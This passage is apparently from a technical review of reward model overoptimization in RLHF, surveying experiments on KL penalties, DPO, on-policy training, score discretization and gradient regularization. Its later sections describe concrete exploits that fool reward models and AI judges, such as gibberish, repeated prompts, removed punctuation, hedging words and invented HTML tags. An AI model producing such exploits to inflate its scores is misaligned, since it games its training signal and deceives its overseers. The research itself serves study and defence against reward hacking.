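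Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to small divergences and extrapolating to larger ones they had already measured. This second formula can't be right very close to zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

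Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every reward model size, so only $\beta$ varied. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location, small changes in it move the peak a long way. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from 55 to 181 nats and raises the best gold reward from 0.89 to 1.35. A proxy reward or KL divergence that is safe with one reward model can therefore be harmful with another.

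More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped far less than adding new data. Averaged over model sizes, the test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less. The evidence is limited to two sizes, but it gives no sign that a more capable policy finds exploits faster.

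### Exploits in ordinary sentences

Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected using a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
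| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

One riddle gives noisier evidence than an average over many prompts, but it shows what these exploits can look like. The tornado answer is a grammatical sentence that a small reward model happens to score highly. About a hundred samples are enough to find it, without an input gradient.

The proxy reward models were trained on pairs of the starting policy's responses, and best-of-n chose among more responses from much the same distribution. Gold reward still fell once n was large enough, which is a problem for the idea that staying near the data manifold protects a policy. The proxies were reliable for typical responses but not for the few they scored highest.

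Gao and colleagues separate two causes, using names from an existing classification of Goodhart effects. The first, regressional Goodhart, is plain noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of proxy reward brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward on average. With a noise variance a quarter as large as the gold variance, that is 0.8 points. Noise of this kind makes the proxy promise too much, but it never makes gold reward fall.

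They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds for typical responses fails for extreme ones. Under this interpretation of the fitted curves, noise lowers $\alpha$ and extremal errors produce $\beta$. They did not test the interpretation separately.

The same reading suggests remedying this by collecting new labels as the policy changes and retraining the reward model on them. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round and the distances $d$ add up, $k$ rounds raise the final gold reward by $\beta d\ln k$. Four rounds would add 1.2 at the peak in the example above, more than doubling the gain. The researchers didn't run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

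### What this implies for each measure of speed

The derivation of the best-of-n formula suggests why PPO used so much more KL divergence. Best-of-n changes a response's probability only according to its score, so all of its divergence comes from selecting for score. PPO changes parameters that all responses share, so many probabilities shift for reasons unrelated to reward.

Neither PPO nor best-of-n had the reward model's input gradient, so the gradient can't explain the difference between them. Two optimizers with the same access to the reward model can therefore get very different results per nat of KL divergence. If a straight-through run peaked at a higher or lower KL divergence than PPO, that alone would be little evidence about whether sampling protects against exploitation. For the same reason, we can't tell from the 10 to 12 nats in Nel's GRADE-STE run how close that policy was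 to its peak.

Reported KL figures can also mislead when their unit is unclear. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at that point was about 0.007 nats. That drop in accuracy requires at least 0.057 nats per response, so unless the drop was largely chance, the logged figure can't be for whole responses. If it is an average per token, the divergence from the initial model would be about 2 nats for a 300-token response. Comparing this run with Gao and colleagues' curves without checking the unit would then make the exploitation appear to require hundreds of times less KL divergence than it did.

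Without a KL penalty, the divergence in PPO grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula for reinforcement learning then gives the fraction of the best possible gain that a run keeps if it stops too early or too late, whatever the coefficients. A run stopped at half the ideal number of steps keeps 85% of that gain. A run that continues for twice the ideal number keeps 61%, and one that continues for 2.7 times keeps none. Any delay that sampling provides is useful only if developers stop within this window, and they can't tell when to stop from the proxy reward, because it is still rising.

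PPO and best-of-n reached roughly the same gold reward at a given proxy reward, even though best-of-n picks from the starting policy's responses and PPO updates the policy thousands of times. The match was not exact. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. The overall similarity suggests that overoptimization depends more on the reward model's errors than on how an optimizer searches for them.

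If that also held for gradient-based training, withholding the gradient would only delay overoptimization. But PPO and best-of-n both use the reward model to score sampled text, so they may miss the same errors. Gradient-based training could still find errors that neither method would ever sample, and the resulting policy could then have a lower gold reward at the same proxy reward.

### When no separate reward model exists

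Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods skip the reward model. They start from the formula for the best KL-penalized policy $\pi^*$, with $\beta$ again the price of divergence. Solving it for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting this into the usual loss for preferences yields

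$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_\ell)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_\ell)}\right),$$

which trains the policy directly on people's choices. In its original form, DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons and samples nothing during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4, the gold judge, compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

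Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, the models often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model did worst and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated little or not at all under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of which method produced it.

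These runs did not involve searching for texts that a reward model overrates, so something else must explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons cover a tiny part of all possible responses and barely constrain the policy's probabilities for the rest. Suppose the data rank response A above B once and B above A once, and include no judgement of a third response, C. The loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between A and B or gives almost all of it to C. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

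In PPO and best-of-n experiments, the stronger evidence that a policy has discovered exploits is that the proxy reward of its own text keeps rising while gold reward falls. A rise and fall in quality is not enough to show that it has.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) combined DPO with fresh samples. At each step the policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge model chose one, and DPO made the chosen story more likely. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The smaller judges learned from its choices, some to answer at once and others to write out their reasoning first.

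With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's Elo rating from the gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy had written roughly 177,000 stories. On the usual version of the Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak to one from step 460 about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge that had no further training was rated slightly higher at the same step, at 542.

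A judge that reasons in words before giving its verdict also blocks the gradient internally, because its reasoning consists of sampled tokens. The policy still overoptimized severely. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the lower peaks.

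### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that knows only $M$ comparisons and stays within $K$ nats of a starting policy that ignores reward can gain at most

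$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The minimum includes a limit in $K$ because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't favour good responses very strongly. It includes a limit in $M$ because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and even with their exact gold rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best relevant one. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times the data, raises the limit in $M$ by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

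The limit applies to any method of training the policy, including gradient-based ones. The input gradient comes from the reward model, which in this setting has only the information in the comparisons. The gradient can help an optimizer reach high proxy rewards sooner, but it adds no information about which responses are really good, so a method that uses it would have the same ceiling on gold reward as one that doesn't.

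The formula predicts only that extra divergence stops helping once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, but in experiments gold reward often falls when a policy diverges too far. In the proof, the proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so maximizing the proxy can't lower expected gold reward. Real reward models lack this guarantee and overrate some responses. The theoretical model also treats responses as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses that weren't compared.

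The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, which allowed up to 8 nats of divergence, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They also reweighted the same responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ to approximate the ideal KL-penalized policy.

With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80%, but one in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so these ten data points hardly distinguish it from the predicted curve. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset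 covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so part of the improvement could come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

The study supports the idea that more data allows more optimization before quality peaks. It didn't train a policy, so it doesn't measure how quickly PPO or any other training method would reach that peak.

### Gold models are also reward models

These experiments included no runs that used the input gradient, so they can't show how much sampling delays exploitation, if at all. They do limit how large the protection could be, because policies passed the peak within ordinary amounts of training.

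The gold scores may be unreliable. In the riddle above, the gold model rated the pothole answer higher than the sponge. The gold and proxy models in Gao and colleagues' experiment also shared an architecture, and the researchers acknowledge that reward models may make correlated errors. As with the LMUnit judge, shared errors would hide some exploitation, so quality could peak earlier than the gold scores indicate. Raychev and colleagues rechecked part of their results with a different learned judge, but the results were inconclusive overall.

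Human ratings also confirm overoptimization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that people rated the policy poorly when PPO ran without a KL penalty. But the result is a rating for a whole run, so it doesn't show when quality peaked.

Even a reward model that agreed perfectly with the labels might not reward what is good, because labellers may choose what looks good instead. Gao and colleagues wrote in an online summary of their paper that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty in specifying what an AI system should aim for. Their experimental design excludes it, since the gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

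They also warned against extrapolating to more capable systems, because they thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and the fitted curves might not hold for policies that could. A policy that can work out what its reward model is likely to overrate could write an exploit on purpose, using ordinary tokens, instead of finding one by chance. The score would then reinforce it.

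## What happens when the restraints on drift are changed

Several restraints besides sampling keep a fine-tuned policy close to ordinary text. The policy starts from a pretrained model, each update is small, most versions of RLHF penalize KL divergence, and developers stop training early. Some of the effect attributed to sampling may therefore come from these other restraints. Researchers have loosened or replaced several of them without changing how the policy samples tokens.

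### Loosening the KL penalty

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They subtracted a KL penalty from each summary's reward to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

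The paper's last table shows summaries from a policy that optimized the reward model too hard. According to *on learning to summarize*, that policy trained without an auxiliary term in the loss, presumably this penalty. The reward model otherwise predicted people's preferences well, but it gave high scores to summaries ending in one rude phrase, and the policy learned to add it.

A KL penalty might have prevented this, depending on its strength and on how rarely the starting model ended summaries that way. That model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, so rude endings may not have been very rare. A few samples from an over-optimized run also don't show how long the exploit took to appear.

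*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes Gwern's folk-music runs, which used OpenAI's code. The code adjusts the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target. Gwern thought the original settings prevented exploration, so he cut the penalty coefficient from 0.15 to 0.02 and raised the target from 6 to 25 nats. He also lowered the learning rate at least tenfold and, to fit his two graphics cards, used 18 tunes per step instead of 512. Runs still collapsed after 3,000 to 9,000 steps despite the lower learning rate, having scored only about 54,000 to 162,000 tunes.

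When Gwern restored the stronger penalty, the policy still collapsed, but in a single abrupt failure after a long steady period rather than a gradual decline in two stages. This looks like the takeoff of a rare exploit in the softmax calculation, although one training curve can't confirm that explanation.

A strong KL penalty may not stop a policy from collapsing into one repetitive tune because, as Gwern notes, language models fall into repetition easily even without reinforcement learning. Once a note has repeated several times, another repeat may be almost certain. If each further repeat has a probability of 99% under the starting model, 250 of them add only 2.5 nats. The pretrained start would then have helped the policy reach this exploit instead of keeping it away.

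New labels didn't fix the problem either. Gwern's script automatically marked the collapsed tunes as losers, which helped raise the number of comparisons from about 7,400 to 25,508. In a comment under *on learning to summarize*, he says he sometimes let the divergence go high to collect adversarial tunes for labelling, but the next run would find slightly different ones. He suspected that the small reward model couldn't recognize exact repetition as a general pattern.

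For the final test, Gwern stopped a run at about 7,000 steps, shortly before he expected it to collapse. In blind comparisons with tunes from the model before reinforcement learning, he preferred the new ones in 93 of 210 cases, or 44%. Chance could easily produce a result this far below half. Stopping early avoided the collapse, but reinforcement learning had not improved the tunes.

### The penalty at equal KL divergence

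These runs can't show whether a penalty makes a policy better or only limits how far it moves. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty in their gold-model experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward levelled off earlier with a penalty, but at any given KL divergence from the starting model it was the same as without one. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

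The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, probably because it discourages changes that increase divergence without raising that reward. But the gold reward didn't rise, so the extra proxy reward was all error. By the measures used earlier, the penalty slowed exploitation per step, made no difference per nat of divergence, and made exploitation worse per unit of proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update, which also slows drift, seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit KL penalty did, and they didn't know why. If they are right, small updates cause some of the effect that people usually attribute to the KL penalty.

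### Learning from the policy's own samples

Policies that train on their own samples also tend to stay near the starting model even without a penalty for moving away. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) studied this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others used supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

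The GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much of theirs. KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in how much performance the language models lost. GRPO reached the same accuracy with a much smaller divergence.

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. It trains on the policy's own current samples (on-policy training), and it makes bad samples less probable as well as good ones more probable. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

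| | Trains on its own samples | Trains on outside answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses correct answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE: small divergence | Supervised fine-tuning: large divergence |
| Also uses incorrect answers | GRPO: small divergence | SimPO: large divergence |

All four methods train on discrete tokens, so discreteness can't explain the difference between them, which comes from the source of the training text. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and also finds that KL regularization isn't the cause. In its experiments, supervised training on samples taken once from the initial policy wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new samples at every epoch reduced it substantially.

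A short calculation shows why a policy's own samples keep it close. Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ answers a question correctly a quarter of the time. For any policy $q$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln 4+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,\text{correct})\big).$$

The second term is zero only if $q$ gives the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions. That policy is 1.4 nats from the starting model. Keeping only the model's correct samples produces exactly this distribution, whereas a human-written answer may be one the model would almost never have given. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass.

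This would protect against rare exploits if the reward were pass-or-fail. Suppose a grader accepts a quarter of all responses, including an exploit that the starting model writes once in a million responses. The closest policy that always passes would write the exploit only four times in a million. In the softmax calculation the exploit ends up even rarer, because among equally rewarded responses the likelier ones gain probability faster.

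Reward models rarely give two outputs the same score, so this protection mostly disappears. Without a KL penalty, an exploit that scores even slightly higher will eventually dominate. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers and measured forgetting, so their experiments show how far policies drift but not how quickly they exploit a flawed reward.

A straight-through run also generates text from its current policy, so supplying the input gradient wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage of on-policy training. Nel's straight-through run drifted much further than REINFORCE, but it also learned much more.

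### Making the scores coarser

Developers can create ties on purpose by rounding a reward model's scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many reward models give very different scores to equally good responses. For a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both had won titles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

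The method scores each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount. Every response in a group gets the group's rank as its reward. The policy still samples tokens and trains with GRPO.

To test this against a known flaw, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on two kinds of comparison. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions correctly and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, both were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. By step 112, its answer to one riddle was full of "possibly". With grouped scores, the policy hedged less and had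 settled on a sensible answer by step 64.

With raw scores, the policy could presumably reach the exploit gradually, since each extra hedge could raise the score a little. Grouping removes many of those small rewards. It would not remove an error large enough to put the exploit in a group of its own, but it would limit the damage, because no error can raise a response above the top rank.

Limiting the scores isn't enough by itself. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when hedging made up 10% of the comparisons, but performance collapsed when hedging made up 20%.

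Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks. Grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers count none of the other 14 as worse, which is generous. With one reward model and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 33.4% with grouped scores and 51.6% without them, because one of the three runs with grouped scores failed and started answering example questions from the prompt. The researchers counted this as no significant difference because the three runs varied so much.

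These experiments show that exploitation depends on how fine-grained the score is, even when the tokens are discrete in both cases. Grouping scores into ranks would also block an input gradient, because a small change in the score usually leaves the rank unchanged. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for a sampled token.

### Steering towards flatter regions

Another approach leaves the scores alone and trains the policy to avoid places where they change sharply. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximize

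$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward, $\phi$ stands for its parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularization. The gradient here is the ordinary score-function one, with respect to the policy's parameters. The method never uses the reward model's input gradient.

A large gradient means that a small change to the policy would change its average score a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model is probably wrong where the gradient is large. If true quality varies smoothly, two very similar responses should be about equally good, so a large difference between their scores must be an error. Penalizing the gradient steers training towards broad peaks in the score rather than narrow ones.

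In practice, the method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, computes the gradient again on the same samples and uses the difference between the two gradients. This raised the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the samples takes 7.4 seconds, so the increase matters little.

The researchers compared the method with a KL penalty in two settings. In the first, a reward model was trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences on general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano then judged the policy's responses against reference answers. In the second, the policy solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and rewarded each solution from 1 to 5, while the researchers separately measured true accuracy.

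| Task and policy size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

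The instruction rows give win rates and the mathematics rows give accuracy. Without regularization, the larger mathematics policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, both of which can be produced by sampling ordinary tokens. The policies' gradients grew as they began to fool the judge.

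The KL penalty also helped in every row, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that it only acts like early stopping. In the instruction experiments, the researchers already stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training, and the penalty still helped. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since they searched for the best penalty strength at each model size and the unregularized runs had no such setting. Their version of GRPO also makes only one update per batch, so it lacks PPO's limit on repeated updates. An explicit penalty may matter more without that limit.

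In another experiment that bears on the same disagreement, they periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds have the same optimum as one run with a penalty coefficient of $\beta/i$. But for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, no fixed $\beta$ matched the gold reward of the runs with resets, which suggests that the optimum alone doesn't determine the outcome. The resets raised this model's win rate, as judged by the gold model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. For the strongest of the four models they tried, the resets made almost no difference.

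Resets require many more updates, so some of their benefit may come from the extra updates rather than from flatter regions. Still, two methods with the same theoretical optimum produced policies of very different quality, so comparing score-function and pathwise training only by their optimum could miss a similar difference.

The theory behind gradient regularization assumes that responses vary continuously and that the policy follows a normal distribution. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that text has no obvious measure of distance between responses. They also warn that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A reward model that overrates length might have this kind of error, because its scores would rise gently over a wide range of responses.

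### What each comparison isolates

| Experiment | What changed | Main limit on what it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues' last table | The KL penalty, apparently removed | A few samples, with no measure of speed |
| Gwern's restored penalty | The strength of the KL penalty | A weak reward model and no controlled repeats |
| Gao and colleagues' penalty runs | The explicit KL penalty, compared at equal divergence | PPO's own limit on updates stayed in place |
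| *RL's Razor* | Whether the training text came from the current policy | Forgetting, not exploitation |
| *Discretizing Reward Models* | The fineness of the scores | One policy model and one training algorithm |
| Ackermann and colleagues' comparison | The penalty on sharp changes in reward | No comparison at equal KL divergence |

None of these experiments changed whether the policy sampled discrete tokens, so they can't measure how much protection discreteness gives. They do show that it isn't enough to prevent reward exploitation. With the same judge and the same kind of sampling, the larger mathematics policy ended at 1.9% or 67.8% accuracy depending on the regularization.

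The effect of starting from a pretrained model is harder to test separately. A policy with random weights would write gibberish, which a reward model trained on ordinary text couldn't score reliably. On-policy training would also lose the realistic samples it depends on, so any extra exploitation could come from losing either the pretrained start or those samples.

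## Deliberate searches for text that fools reward models

In nearly all the experiments so far, the policy began by writing ordinary text. Researchers who attack reward models on purpose can start without such a policy, or reward the policy for finding errors. Their searches show which errors exist and whether an optimizer that uses only scores can find them.

A policy that samples tokens has zero vocabulary error because it always produces real tokens, but those tokens don't have to form ordinary text. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{10{,}000}$ different responses of 2,048 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A reward model trained on people's preferences between readable answers has learned almost nothing about gibberish.

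### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested what happens when a policy optimizes in that region. They trained policies with GRPO, using only the reward model's scores and no KL penalty, in two settings that deliberately started the search outside natural language in different ways. The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama. It ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score a good response above bad ones. The second target was a similar model built on Qwen.

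After training, they scored eight responses to each of 100 new prompts and compared each score with the score for GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish, setting 1 | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
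| Gibberish, setting 2 | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

In setting 2, the Llama-based model scored the gibberish 26 points above GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5's answers only 21 points above random tokens. The high-scoring responses were repeated fragments of code and of several languages, and they plainly didn't answer the prompt.

So a reward model can be badly wrong about text made entirely of real tokens, and an optimizer can discover this without the input gradient. Sampled responses also gave the search enough reward signal to improve. Before training in setting 2, the responses scored −18.15 on average, worse than random tokens, and only 9 of the 800 beat GPT-5's answers. Some of those nine may have won because GPT-5's answers were weak. But if any were early versions of the exploit, the exploit's initial probability was up to about 1%, and the softmax calculation predicts a short delay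 for exploits that common.

The result is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues moved the search away from ordinary text because, they note, earlier attacks that used reinforcement learning stayed within what a language model naturally writes. That fits the claim that a normal policy's starting point restrains it. But they ran no comparison that started from ordinary text, so we can't tell whether or how soon an unpenalized policy would have found the same gibberish.

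### Short gibberish scores badly

The text that reward models score highest can be sensible, or at least on topic. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. In the rankings they print, sensible words such as "LOVE" come first. They then used a gradient-guided search to find the longer responses that a 2-billion-parameter model scored highest and lowest. The high-scoring responses were ungrammatical but on topic, and the low-scoring ones were strings of programming code.

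They also found that the reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones, in some cases even after allowing for how positive the words were. This bias would lead a policy to use common words more often.

Length may explain the difference from Zhang and colleagues' result. When they truncated the successful responses from setting 1 to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers. It then jumped from about +7 to above +30 when they scored all 2,048 tokens. A search limited to about 20 tokens could therefore miss such errors, though the two groups also attacked different reward models.

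### How far away the errors are

Perplexity roughly measures how unlikely a policy is to write a given string. A perplexity of 100 means that a language model gives each token, on a geometric average, a probability of one in 100. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) studied AI judges whose yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is correct serves as the reward. They put the perplexity of strings found by gradient-based attacks at $10^6$ to $10^8$ and argue that a real policy would never sample them. Their own search followed a language model's likely next tokens instead of gradients, and it found short strings with perplexities between 1 and 100 that also fooled judges.

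For a three-token string, a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a probability of one in a thousand, and a perplexity of $10^6$ to one in $10^{18}$. By the softmax calculation, training could find the first string quickly and would effectively never find the second. Shared parameters may speed up the search, but the gap is very large. If a reward model has errors at both perplexities, ordinary training will probably reach the low-perplexity errors long before the high-perplexity ones matter.

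### A search that starts from ordinary text

Bukharin and colleagues looked for the nearer errors. They trained an ordinary chat model using two reward models, the target and another for comparison. Training rewarded the chat model most for responses that the target scored above the starting model's average and the comparison model scored very low.

Disagreement between reward models is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. In a test with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was only −0.05 for the starting model's responses, but −0.70 for the responses the search produced. The search therefore worked by pushing disagreement far beyond its normal range.

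Human annotators compared 50 pairs of responses for each method. An attack succeeded if the target reward model gave one response a higher score and the annotator preferred the other. For comparison, the researchers trained policies on the target's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Target | Example of what the search found | Success of the search | Success of plain overoptimization |
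|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Nonsense in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | No punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The nonsense in the second row shows that a policy can start out producing ordinary text and still move partly away from it. Under plain overoptimization, responses mostly stayed ordinary and were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

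The gap in the table mixes errors that plain training hasn't reached with errors that it would never lead to, however long it ran. The search only required a response to score above average, whereas plain training pushes the model towards the highest score. If a response without punctuation scores slightly above average and a well-written one scores higher still, plain training pushes the model towards the well-written one.

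The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another, so most of them exploited quirks of a single network. The second reward model's score was enough to guide the policy towards these attacks without the input gradient.

AI judges, which often stand in for gold reward, missed many of the attacks. Human annotators labeled 83% of attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target successful, while DeepSeek-R1 labeled 71% successful and Llama 405B only 24%.

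### Counting queries with and without the gradient

These searches differ in too many ways to show how much searching the gradient would have saved. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) gave different attacks the same budget of 256 scored candidates per step for up to 512 steps. Each attack took a response that the benchmark marks as worse and tried to edit it until it outscored the better one. A failed search counted as 512 steps.

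One attack made random changes to characters and words. Another used the input gradient to choose which tokens to swap. A third used no gradient and took plausible replacement words from a language model that fills in gaps.

| Model under attack | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible words, no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion | 215 steps (84%) | 166 steps (88%) | 118 steps (94%) |
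| Skywork reward model, 3 billion | 347 steps (57%) | 308 steps (68%) | 180 steps (90%) |
| Skywork reward model, 1 billion | 198 steps (86%) | 230 steps (86%) | 111 steps (95%) |
| Their own reward model, 3 billion | 98 steps (93%) | 94 steps (95%) | 49 steps (99%) |
| Search-engine retriever | 63 steps (100%) | 16 steps (100%) | 34 steps (100%) |

The percentages are success rates. Against the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked with gibberish, the search took an average of about 55,000 scored candidates with random edits, 42,000 with the gradient and 30,000 with plausible words. Across the four reward models, searches with the gradient took between 23% fewer and 16% more steps than random edits. Even the largest saving was far smaller than the 200-fold saving in queries for images. The gradient helped more against the retriever, a much smaller model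 that scores how well a passage matches a search query, where it cut the number of steps by almost three quarters.

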